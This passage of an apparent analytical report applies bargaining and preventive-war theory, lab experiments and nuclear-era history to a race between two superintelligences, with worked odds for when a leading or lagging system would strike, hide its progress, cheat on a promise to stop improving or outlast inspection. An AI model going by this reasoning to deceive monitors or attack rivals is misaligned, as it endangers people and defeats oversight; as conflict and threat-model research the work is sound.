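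Fear of a later war can itself also be a motive to strike. In Fearon's model, the declining side doesn't expect a later attack, because power shifts only one way. Bas and Coe let the advantage pass back and forth, and found that the prospect of a future war can cause war now.

Suppose two equal systems know that one of them will make a breakthrough next week that gives it a 90% chance of winning a war, and that war would destroy 20% of what is at stake. One system thinks it has only a 45% chance of making the breakthrough. Its chance of winning a war next week is then 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.46. If both will stay at peace and split the preserved 20% equally, it can expect 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.10 = 0.47 by waiting, compared with 0.40 by fighting today. But whichever system makes the breakthrough may attack, knowing that its rival will copy it within weeks. In that case waiting is worth only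 0.37, so the system with the 45% chance strikes now.

### Whether a visible build-up deters itself

This report has so far treated the leader's growth as automatic. Debs and Monteiro argue that the shifts in power most likely to cause war nearly always result from a decision. Political Violence at a Glance illustrates their argument with Japan and West Germany in the 1980s, whose economies grew quickly compared with America's. Both countries chose not to build powerful militaries, and the United States never treated them as military threats. Iran's economy was if anything declining relative to America's, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position.

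In their theory, war requires uncertainty, because a rival could deter a build-up that it fully observed. A state that wants more power has a reason to hide its work, so its rival can't treat a lack of evidence as proof that it isn't arming. The rival may attack a state that is arming in secret, or one that isn't arming at all.

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States couldn't observe Iraq well enough to rule one out, and went to war to prevent a shift in power that was not going to happen.

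The political scientist David Lake objected that the administration wasn't uncertain, since nearly everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. A commenter on Matthew Kocher's article objected, conversely, that a source inside the regime had told American officials there were no weapons. Kocher replied that officials might have suspected a double agent or found other evidence more convincing.

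Lake's point seems more serious. The theory can account for the officials' certainty, because it concerned something they couldn't see, and full visibility would presumably have shown them they were wrong. But confidence changes what would have prevented the war. A doubtful rival might accept a moderately good inspection, while a convinced one may treat a clean result as proof that the other side is good at hiding things.

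The same mistake could happen between two superintelligences. In the earlier inspection example, a laggard that started out 50% sure the leader was keeping its promise, and could catch only 60% of cheats, would strike even after a clean result. In about seven out of ten such strikes, the leader would have been keeping its promise.

Better monitoring prevents many of these mistakes and discourages the leader from breaking a promise to stop improving. Keeping the promise is worth 0.60 to the leader, while breaking it is worth 0.96 if it succeeds and 0.48 if the laggard notices immediately and attacks. The leader therefore keeps its promise if its chance of getting caught is above 75%.

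### When improvement takes days

Debs and Monteiro's argument depends on delay as much as visibility. The nuclear programmes they have in mind take years, and a navy that can operate worldwide, Kocher's example for China, might take decades. That delay gives a rival time to see what is happening, argue about it and act.

In the running example, the leader's chance of winning rises by 2.5 percentage points a day. Suppose the laggard is certain to detect cheating, but needs six days to confirm it and prepare an attack. By then the leader has a 75% chance of winning, so a war is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 to it, the same as keeping its promise. If the laggard needs more than six days, the leader is better off cheating, even though it knows it will be caught and attacked.

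The laggard could deter cheating by keeping an attack ready at all times, but the leader couldn't easily tell whether that attack was about to begin, which would give it a motive to strike first. Both would be safer if the laggard had a fast response to cheating that would be useless in a surprise attack, such as destroying chips the leader had placed in escrow.

Machine speed might also help the laggard monitor the leader. The laggard could analyse in minutes what would take a human intelligence agency months, and might notice changes in the leader's electricity use or network traffic. But software leaves fewer traces than a reactor, and the leader could do its research on machines it already runs for other purposes.

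States may struggle to act on what they see of a rival's AI progress. IAPS expects China to follow American AI development closely, using advanced espionage. But Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence of it, and may find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. A superintelligent laggard would readily take the leader seriously, so this source of restraint would disappear.

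### Watching a rival until it is nearly ready

Even a side willing to attack may want to watch first. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by Bas and Coe, models a state trying to build nuclear weapons while a rival watches with imperfect intelligence. Without a deal, the rival waits until the state seems close to success and then attacks.

An earlier version, *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, describes the programme's two stages. In each period, the programme completes the first stage with probability ε. After that, it completes the second with probability λ per period. It can also complete both in the same period, with probability ελ. The watcher sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached and otherwise learns nothing.

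If the watcher wouldn't attack a programme it knew to be in the second stage, it won't attack at all. If it would, it tolerates the first stage, because attacking then would bring forward the damage from a war that might never be necessary. It attacks when it learns that the programme has reached the second stage, or when it has gone too long without news.

When there is no news, the watcher knows that the programme hasn't succeeded yet, but not which stage it has reached. Suppose the first stage is fairly easy (ε = 0.3) and the second is hard (λ = 0.1). After one period without news, the chance that the programme has reached the second stage is 28%. It rises to 60% after three periods and 87% after seven, because a programme that still hasn't finished is probably stuck on the hard stage. If the two values are swapped, so that the first stage is the hard one, the chance never rises above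 26%, and the watcher may never feel sure enough to attack.

The outcome depends a good deal on luck, and Bas and Coe match the possible paths to real cases:

- The programme may succeed sooner than anyone expected, as the Soviet one did in 1949.
- The watcher may discover dangerous progress and attack, as Israel did against reactors in Iraq and Syria.
- A long silence may lead to an attack based on an estimate. They suggest, more tentatively, that Egypt's fear of an Israeli bomb played this part in 1967.
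- Reassuring news may arrive just in time, as when inspectors found that Iraq's programmes were still rudimentary in the 1990s.

States have rarely launched preventive attacks, even when they thought a rival was close to getting nuclear weapons. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 cases and found that in peacetime the likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6% when the rival was estimated to be less than four years from success and 1.9% when it was estimated to be further away. States were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when they thought the rival was that close.

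If Bas and Coe's model is applied to superintelligences, the leader would often be the side watching a rival's programme, and that programme would be the laggard's unfinished defence. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.90 today and 0.60 once the defence is finished, and each side loses 0.05 of the prize by fighting. In the model, fighting now is then worth 0.85 of the prize to the leader, while peace after the defence is finished is worth 0.65.

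If the leader waits one more day, it can get at most all of that day's benefits, which is 0.15 of a day's benefits more than it would get from war. If the laggard finishes its defence that day, the leader loses 0.20 of each later day's benefits. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the future is worth about 7,000 days of benefits, so the leader should wait only if the chance of the laggard finishing that day is below about 0.01%.

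A nuclear programme in its early stages might have only a small chance of success in a given year, so a rival state can wait and watch it. A laggard that expects to finish its defence in a few weeks has a higher chance than that of finishing on any given day. Bas and Coe allow for this case, because the watching state in their model attacks at the very beginning if its rival is too likely to get through both stages at once. Their result that attackers wait is therefore a weak guide to fast takeoffs, unless the leader is nearly certain to detect the last stage in advance or its own odds are still improving quickly.

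### Secrecy and better intelligence

A side that is catching up usually gains by hiding its progress. Bas and Coe compare a watcher that sees everything with one that sees nothing. The first can wait until its rival is certain to succeed at the next step, then attack. The second doesn't know which of many possible dates success will come on, so no single day looks urgent, and its rival may happen to succeed before it attacks.

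A laggard whose defence is going badly may do better to allow inspection, because proof of its poor progress could persuade the leader to put off an attack. If the defence is going well, the laggard would want to delay inspection for as long as it could. But a leader that understood this would take a refusal as a sign of progress, so a laggard that delayed too long might provoke the attack it was trying to avoid.

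Faster progress doesn't always help the side making it. In the simulations in *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, making the first stage easier generally led the watcher to attack sooner, and the programme became less likely to succeed overall. A laggard that obtained many chips might therefore be worse off if the leader found out before the chips became useful.

Better intelligence makes mistaken wars rarer, but a small improvement to poor intelligence can make the watcher wait longer for news, which gives the rival's programme more chances to succeed. Whether that is a failure depends on the goal, since the success of a laggard's purely defensive system may end the danger of war.

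### Conditions that favour waiting

A laggard has the best case for waiting when the gap will soon close without a strike, for example because the leader is near a ceiling or the laggard is about to steal its software. *Against racing to AGI* argues that current security can't stop states from stealing AI models, so a competitor may always be able to catch up if it can use and improve what it takes. The laggard should also wait if a stall is likely and it expects good terms afterwards, or if its defence will be ready before the leader can attack.

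The laggard may also have to wait because striking wouldn't work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could always eliminate a rival's AI programme. If the leader has hidden copies of itself, the laggard might destroy the leader's known data centres and lose its own chips, yet leave the leader able to recover. The laggard's chance of winning would then be well below the 40% in the running example.

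The leader should wait while its odds are improving faster than the laggard's defence threatens to reduce them, and while it can survive a surprise attack. Later on, when its growth slows, it needs a different reason. Retaliation can provide one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for a nuclear first strike, in which the prize has to be worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

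where I is the cost of attacking, π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can use them, and D is the damage if that fails. If attacking costs almost nothing and retaliation would do damage worth twice the prize, the attacker needs better than a two-in-three chance. A leader at its peak might have that against a laggard an eighth as capable, but probably wouldn't two weeks later if the laggard was still growing.

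The same circumstances often push the two sides in opposite directions. Rapid growth gives the leader a reason to wait and the laggard a reason to strike, while a nearby ceiling on capabilities does the reverse. Both have good reason to wait only if the coming shift in power is small or far off, neither can gain much by striking first, or each can do serious damage after being attacked.

The chances of a deal may follow a similar pattern. In later work on nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal when a programme has barely begun or seems close to success. The threat of immediate conflict enforces a late deal, but the deal must offer more to the state that gives up its programme, and a state that expects such an offer will refuse an earlier, less generous one.

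A laggard might likewise hold out until its defence was nearly finished. A state can be close to success for years, which leaves time to negotiate, but for a superintelligence that period might last a day. The leader would have to decide within that day whether to make an offer or attack.

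## What experiments, past rivalries and the AI race between states show

In the bargaining model, a small change in the numbers can turn certain peace into certain war. People in the same position behave less consistently. The evidence on their behavior comes from laboratory games, past rivalries between states and, more speculatively, the debate over whether states would attack each other's AI projects.

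### Power shifts in the laboratory

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 470 students in Nanjing play a game about a coming shift in power. One player in each pair is rising and the other is declining. In each of two stages, the rising player offers the declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight in either stage cancels every offer and costs each side 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20. The declining player wins 80% of fights in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

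With an 80% chance of winning, the declining player expects 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens from attacking in the first stage. The rising player can offer at most 10 in that stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, when a fight would be worth only 1 to its opponent. So in theory, the declining player should attack immediately, whatever the offer. If its chance of winning in the first stage is only 70%, attacking is worth 9, and the rising player can prevent a fight by offering 9.

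Only the declining player could start a fight, so fear of being attacked could not be a motive. The game therefore isolates the motive in Fearon's account, the wish to avoid a bad peace later.

Abbink and colleagues also tried versions in which the rising player's offers for both stages were binding, the players could chat for two minutes before each round, or the same two people played each other for all 20 rounds. In two more versions, they raised or lowered the cost of fighting. The table shows how often declining players attacked in the first stage.

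| Version | Value of attacking | Theory predicts | Attacked | Attacked when offered all 10 tokens |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Basic game | 11 | War | 57% | 47% |
| Smaller shift in power | 9 | Peace | 41% | 25% |
| Binding offers | 11 | Peace | 44% | – |
| Chat before each round | 11 | War | 29% | 23% |
| Same partner throughout | 11 | War | 37% | 33% |
| Fighting costs 9 each | 7 | Peace | 27% | 8% |
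| Fighting costs 1 each | 15 | War | 72% | 65% |

As the theory predicts, players attacked more when the shift in power was larger or fighting was cheaper, and less when offers were binding. But the theory also predicts attack rates of either 100% or 0%, and the actual rates were much closer together.

Caution may explain why some players didn't attack. In the basic game, an attack wins 15 tokens four times out of five and loses 5 otherwise, so a player who dislikes risk might prefer a certain 10. Ten tokens is also half of everything at stake, so it looks fair. But fairness had a limited effect. When fighting cost few tokens, 65% of players attacked even after the rising player had offered them half.

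Players' concern for fairness also caused fights that the theory doesn't predict. When fighting cost 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have been enough, but declining players often held out for 10. In the basic game, those who reached the second stage still fought 11% of the time, almost always after offers that totalled less than half. These fights were never worthwhile, since they yielded only 1 token on average.

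A superintelligence might have neither of these habits. If it valued each additional unit of energy or computing power equally, it would take any gamble with a better average result than peace, so it would attack more often than the students did. It would also accept an unfair offer slightly better than war, so it would fight less often where the theory predicts peace.

For any given offer, the students attacked about 1.6 percentage points more often with each round they played. Abbink and colleagues interpret this as players learning the best strategy. However, the estimate combines data from the basic game and the version in which a good enough offer should bring peace, so some players may instead have become less forgiving.

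### What talk and promises changed

Letting players chat freely halved the rate of attacks, although nothing they said was binding. In the basic game, players typed in a plan for the second stage, which had no measurable effect. With chat, pairs often settled on either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. Declining players rejected an opening offer of 5 tokens 66% of the time in the basic game, but 31% when they could chat.

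Accepting 5 tokens makes sense only if the declining player expects a decent offer later, when the rising player will be free to give nothing. The leader in the running example can't make that kind of promise believable. Many people feel bound by what they say in a conversation, even to a stranger they won't meet again, but two superintelligences might not. Each would also know that the other could be an excellent liar.

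Playing the same person repeatedly helped less than talking did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Repeated play also depends on having another round, and a superintelligence that lost a war might never have one.

Binding offers helped less than the theory predicts, because the players still had to choose good terms. The rising player needed to offer at least 11 tokens in total to satisfy the declining player, but 42% of binding offers were lower, and declining players attacked after 60% of those. They also attacked after 32% of the offers that should have satisfied them.

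The rising players therefore gained nothing from being able to bind themselves. They averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 3.7 in the basic game, while the declining players' average rose from 10.2 to 11.8. Two superintelligences would probably make fewer mistakes about the least the other would accept, but only if they agreed on the odds of a war.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2011, the political scientist Dustin Tingley varied how much the future mattered to players. According to Abbink and colleagues, he found more preventive wars when it mattered more. Fearon's condition predicts this, because a patient player cares more about the long period of bad terms after the shift in power. In most other repeated games, patience makes cooperation easier. Two systems with very long-term goals would be among the players most prone to preventive war.

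These players had far less at stake than a superintelligence would. In the first three versions of the Nanjing game, they earned about 10 dollars each. They also knew the exact odds and the exact date of the shift, which real rivals rarely do. The experiments are stronger evidence that the bargaining model identifies the right causes than of how often war would follow.

### Wars between states

To test the theory on real wars, researchers need to know what leaders expected, but records of military strength show only what states had at the time. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model of states' future power and used its forecasts as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it.

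The commitment problem predicts this pattern. But a statistical model's forecast is only a stand-in for what leaders believed. Causation may also run partly the other way, since a state that fears an attack may arm itself, which would raise its expected future power just before the war.

Graham Allison, cited by Abbink and colleagues, examined 16 modern cases of a rising power challenging a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. By contrast, in Bas and Coe's data on nuclear programmes, the likelihood of a preventive attack in peacetime was only about 6%, even when the programme seemed close to success.

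Allison counted wars of any origin in major rivalries, some of which lasted for decades, while Bas and Coe counted attacks meant to stop a particular weapon. Bas and Coe's cases are closer to the decision a superintelligence would face. Even so, the states considering an attack usually had years to watch the rival's weapons programme, and many could tolerate a nuclear-armed rival if they had to.

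### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

The United States twice considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme while it still had the advantage, and both times it decided not to.

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but its advantage was limited. It had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948, and military planners doubted that bombing alone would make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. NSC-68, a major policy review in 1950, rejected preventive war for similar reasons and added that many Americans would find it repugnant.

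American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949, the CIA judged mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

China's nuclear programme prompted more specific American planning. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to stop it or accept an American attack, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

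The United States held back partly because a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance when it had thousands of its own. It was also unclear whether a strike would work. American analysts expected China to use plutonium, but its first bomb used enriched uranium, so an attack on the suspected plutonium plants might not have stopped the test.

In the model's terms, the Soviet bomb threatened a large shift in power, but war would have been very destructive and might not have prevented that shift. The Chinese bomb threatened only a small shift. Neither case meets the conditions under which the model predicts certain war, so American restraint doesn't refute the model.

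A leader with a three-week advantage would share some of these difficulties. It might misjudge when its rival will catch up and might not know where all the important targets are. But it would have much less room to recover from a mistake about timing. The United States still had a larger arsenal and a strong economy after the Soviet nuclear test surprised it in 1949, whereas a leading superintelligence could lose its entire advantage in three weeks.

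Nuclear weapons also made a rival's progress easier to accept. Once each side could destroy the other's cities after being attacked, extra bombs added little, and the United States could keep most of what it had without fighting. A superintelligence that had fallen far behind might have no such protection, so the nuclear cases are better evidence about a leader whose rival is about to catch up than about a laggard that expects to be left with a 5% chance of winning.

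### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers now expect states to treat a rival's AI project as more dangerous than a nuclear programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Knowing this deters each state from trying.

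The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to destroying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would have reason to act whether or not the leading state could control its AI, because a state with control might dominate everyone else, and an uncontrolled AI might threaten everyone.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but the two work differently. Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, points out that nuclear deterrence relied on neither side being able to gain by attacking first, because the victim could always retaliate. MAIM relies on a standing threat to attack first, which Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* reverses the logic of the Cold War.

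Mazarr had already criticised the idea with two colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a direct reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. In his summary of that reply, neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Nor would either know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other almost obsessively, and a misunderstanding could set off a war.

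The lack of a clear threshold would be just as serious for two superintelligences. Suppose the leader's chance of winning starts at 0.60 and rises by 0.025 a day, and the laggard threatens to strike once that chance reaches 0.70, which happens on day four. If the laggard's estimates are typically off by 0.05 and it strikes as soon as one reaches 0.70, it will strike too early about half the time.

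If the laggard waits until it is 95% sure, it will strike a little over three days later on average. By then, fighting is worth only 0.17 to the laggard, down from 0.24 on day four. Fighting is worth 0.63 to the leader, more than the 0.60 it would get by keeping to a 60–40 deal. A threat to strike only after clear proof therefore doesn't deter this leader, but striking without such proof may start an unnecessary war.

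Rehman and colleagues also object that a state could become superintelligent before its rivals attacked and then block their attack. In the running example, the laggard's chance of winning falls to 5% after two weeks, so a threat to strike then would be almost empty. The threat is strongest at the start, when the laggard has the least evidence that it needs to strike.

### Gradual progress and resilience

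Mazarr himself thinks a sudden bid for dominance is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. New scientific ideas need testing and new machines need building, so many advantages would take years to become useful. If so, no single moment would give one state complete control.

If progress is gradual, there is no obvious moment to attack, but the motive remains because small steps can still add up to a large shift in power within two weeks. Uneven progress is more reassuring, because if the leader is far ahead in mathematics but only slightly ahead in cyberattacks and robotics, its chance of winning a war may rise much less than its general ability.

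Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing in AI so that neither fell far behind, and make their societies and computer systems harder to damage. They could hide, disperse and defend their data centres, and keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

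Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar strategy, AGI Rideout, for the United States. The country would make its AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, to deter a war while allowing American research to continue.

The running example shows how resilience could help. Suppose the leader disperses its computers, which cuts the chance that an immediate strike by the laggard succeeds from 40% to 20%. The strike's value to the laggard then falls from 0.32 to 0.16. Assuming the leader's chance of winning still rises to 95%, the laggard does better by waiting if it expects to keep more than 60% of what peace saves. Without the dispersal, it would have done better by striking even if it expected to keep all the savings.

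Resilience on the leader's side alone doesn't give the laggard a fair share, though. It makes striking a worse option for the laggard, so the leader can offer less. A laggard with its own resilient systems is in a better bargaining position, because it can still harm the leader after the shift in power.

### How likely states are to attack

Estimates of the danger differ widely. One argument for a high risk is that rivals can see data centres from satellites but can't see which algorithms run in them. A state that expected to dominate the world would also have trouble making believable promises, so its rivals might prefer even a dangerous war to relying on its goodwill.

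In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning against the American advocates of a race to superintelligence. The advocates assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman reply that, on those assumptions, China or Russia would see an American project as an existential threat and might attack it. They think the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals were unaware of what was at stake, the project stayed secret, or the rivals believed they could win the race.

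The third condition applies in an unusual way when the gap is only weeks. The prospect of catching up gives the laggard a reason to wait and the leader a reason to strike, as a nearby ceiling on capabilities does. A close race is therefore less likely to provoke a desperate attack by the side that is behind, but it is not necessarily safer overall.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma rather than a true prisoner's dilemma. In their view, each state would prefer that nobody raced and would race only if it expected the other to. One reason not to race is that a state might lose control of its own AI. If Katzke and Futerman are right, reliable inspection could be enough to keep both sides from racing. Two superintelligences might have a similar reason for restraint if neither could be sure that its next version would share its goals. If each could improve itself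 without that risk, racing would be more attractive to them than to states.

Burdette and Demelash are much less worried in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They set out the political factors that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to three scenarios in which states might fight over AGI. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

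A leading superintelligence could have the same motive when it reaches a ceiling and its rival is about to catch up. Levy's observation that weak states rarely start preventive wars supports this. However, a state that gets AGI before its rivals may keep its monopoly for years, so it can put off a decision that a superintelligence with a three-week lead can't.

Rendall and colleagues share some of Burdette and Demelash's doubts but consider war more plausible. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which should make either reluctant to attack the other's computers. Yet the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan,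 which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also more easily become a war during an AI race.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI would overcome nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at the first attempt, and could never test the whole plan in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep important systems off computer networks. Even a state with an enormous lead in AI therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

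A leading superintelligence would also be unable to test an attack fully in advance. It could simulate the attack many times, but the simulations would depend on its knowledge of the laggard, which would go out of date if the laggard kept changing its defences. Even a very capable leader would therefore have some reason to doubt a plan that looked certain to work, although it could probably update its plan faster than any human army.

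In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack because it wrongly expects a rival to soon be able to destroy its nuclear weapons. He divides the ways to prevent an attack into making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to punish it, and rewarding restraint. Punishment is difficult if the victim of a cyberattack or an assassination can't prove who was responsible.

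A victim could identify its attacker more easily if only two superintelligences existed, since there would be one obvious suspect. But it could still mistake an accident for sabotage, because a failed training run could result from either a faulty chip or a clever attack. If the trailing superintelligence blamed the leader for every setback, it would soon think it had many reasons to retaliate.

The contributors also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable the rivals are, so a faster and more open race might reduce it. Miles Brundage replies that speed is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security. With a lead of weeks, the uncertain period would be short, but the rivals would also have little time to inspect each other or agree on terms. Kreps's argument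 would apply only if the two systems became more open as well as faster.

### Planning for an attack

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, recommends planning for the possibility of a preventive strike. Its author, Jacob Stokes, a former American official, divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases. At first both are trying to build AGI, then one is about to succeed, then one has it, and finally both do. He warns that these phases may blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

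Stokes recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might try to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends preparing to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. He doesn't assume that AGI would bring immediate dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into economic, military or political power, and some attempts could fail.

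Press coverage focused on the most extreme possibility. The passages quoted in Wilkins (2026) set out options for a state that is behind in the AI race, including infiltration, cyberattack and conventional bombing, but the headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, gives the impression that Stokes is advocating an attack. Stokes suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*, on the French site Developpez.com, reports that he calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

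Limited sabotage would be more useful against a short lead than a long one. If the United States is seven months ahead of China, a cyberattack that delays American research by a week hardly matters. If two superintelligences are 21 days apart and both double in capability every week, delaying the leader by seven days cuts its advantage from a factor of 8 to 4. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.89 to 0.80.

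Theft would damage the prize even less, but it could still provoke the leader. Stealing the leader's newest software would erase most of a laggard's disadvantage, so a leader that discovered an imminent theft might have only hours in which its own attack was still likely to succeed.

Even with a plan, governments would have to judge claims they couldn't easily check. In the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants considered a major Chinese AGI programme and an American company's request for government support. They had to decide whether the technical claims behind both were true. Many recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, which would speed up American AI development.

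So far, the American and Chinese governments don't seem to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr reports that American officials believe they can stay ahead, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. IAPS adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence.

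If the states in the AI race lost their doubts, their present restraint might not last. A superintelligent laggard would have no such doubts to hold it back, and it might recognise each of the leader's advances as something it expected to achieve itself three weeks later.
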